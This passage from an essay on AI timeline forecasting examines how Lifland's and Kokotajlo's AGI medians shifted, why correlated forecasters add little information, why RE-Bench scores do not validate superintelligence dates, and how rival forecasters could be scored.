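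Headlines in November used another kind of date, the early end of a forecast. The one above Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, was that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", but the median of such a forecast could be many years later.

### Good updating or weak models?

New evidence should change a forecast. A move of two or three years is also small compared with Lifland's uncertainty. In August, his range of dates for the Automated Coder spanned decades.

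Good forecasters should not be able to guess the direction of their own next revision, because any reason to expect a change should already have changed the forecast. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. If moves in either direction were equally likely, a run of five in the same direction would happen one time in 16. Kokotajlo's median then moved later four times in a row before turning back in 2026. Such runs are easy to find after the fact, and a median naturally drifts later as time passes without the event. But the first run suggests that Lifland reacted too little to each piece of evidence, and Kokotajlo's reversal suggests that he may have reacted too much to a slow year.

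Their reasons for changing their forecasts also vary in quality. In 2022 Lifland moved his forecast to 2050 because AI had done far better on two tests than he expected, which is ordinary learning from evidence. In July 2025 he moved it to 2033 partly because the group had corrected its model, so the earlier date had depended on a mistake. He remembers moving it to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly because he had spent time with people who expected AGI sooner. Three years earlier he had discounted such people's dates, reasoning that those who expect AGI soon are more likely to work in the field.

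The move in November 2026 followed important new evidence, but it also exposed a weakness in the model, which had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's figures imply. Either METR's estimate is too high or the model's range was too narrow. In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland defends using imperfect models because people have to make decisions that depend on when AGI arrives anyway. Someone considering law school, for example, needs some idea of whether AGI will arrive before they graduate. This is a good reason to make a rough forecast, but not to adopt a plan that works only if AGI arrives in one particular year.

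### Where the uncertainty comes from

People who have seen the same evidence can get very different dates by using different models, as Ege Erdil and Kokotajlo did on Patel's podcast. A panel's median doesn't show how much its experts disagree or how uncertain each of them is. Across the first three LEAP surveys, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation in their forecasts, and the uncertainty that each expert expressed accounted for the other 49%.

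Companies also withhold evidence, including much of what METR relied on at Anthropic. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess in February was that no company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, but they could not rule one out. Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that outsiders might not be able to tell promptly whether this has come true if companies keep their strongest systems to themselves. It is also unclear what probability Anthropic gives its prediction, so nobody can say how much a failure should count against the company.

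Agreement among forecasters is less informative when they learn from one another or use the same source, as many did with METR's report. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty forecasters are worth fewer than two independent ones. Even at 0.2 they are worth only about four. Nobody knows the real correlation among AI forecasters, but it is probably high among those who moved to 2027 in November.

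The hardest problem is that no AI has ever become superintelligent, so forecasters have no past cases to learn from, as insurers do when they estimate the chance of a house fire. Records of other long-range forecasts are the closest substitute. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts* examines predictions about world politics made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as the forecast period lengthened on subjects where expertise had not helped with shorter forecasts. AI experts have recently done better than superforecasters, which is mildly encouraging. But unlike people forecasting superintelligence, the nuclear specialists had earlier cases to study, because some countries had acquired nuclear weapons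 before 1988.

### Why accurate benchmark forecasts don't validate a date

To predict when superintelligence will arrive, a forecaster has to judge both how fast test scores will rise and what a given score means for everything else AI might do. The 2025 results test only the first judgment. Epoch AI cites Lifland and Erdil as two people whose dates differ largely because they disagree about the second. This is how AI Digest respondents who expected HLMI early could forecast 2025 about as well as those who expected it late.

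AI can do well on a test and still be far from doing the real work. By the end of 2025, AI had passed the score of a human expert on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems, but AI companies still needed their researchers. The problems are self-contained and give quick feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

The AI Futures Project's staff forecast AI developments in 2025 well. The project reports that Jonas Vollmer ranked 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st among 413 participants. But Larsen's and Kokotajlo's worst forecasts were on RE-Bench, where they overestimated progress. One question is weak evidence, but this one was the closest to automated AI research, and their early dates for superintelligence depend on that automation.

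Even the arrival of superintelligence would be only weak evidence of who had been the better forecaster. Suppose one person gives a 50% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 and another gives it 20%. If it happens, the evidence favours the first person by 2.5 to 1, and if it doesn't, it favours the second by only 1.6 to 1. Judging calibration, meaning whether events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, takes dozens of forecasts with stated probabilities and definitions that don't change.

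*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts* proposes that rival camps agree on such questions in advance, stake their reputations on the answers and keep a public score. The most useful questions would be those that people who forecast early dates and people who forecast late ones expect to turn out differently, such as how well AI does work that a computer can't check. Epoch AI also wants more data on AI's effects outside the laboratory, because its respondents predicted those effects less well than they predicted test scores.

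*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the main predictions of a 2024 essay series that expected AGI by 2027. After two years, three predictions were on track and one, that openly available models would fade, was clearly wrong. The other four were still open or too early to grade.
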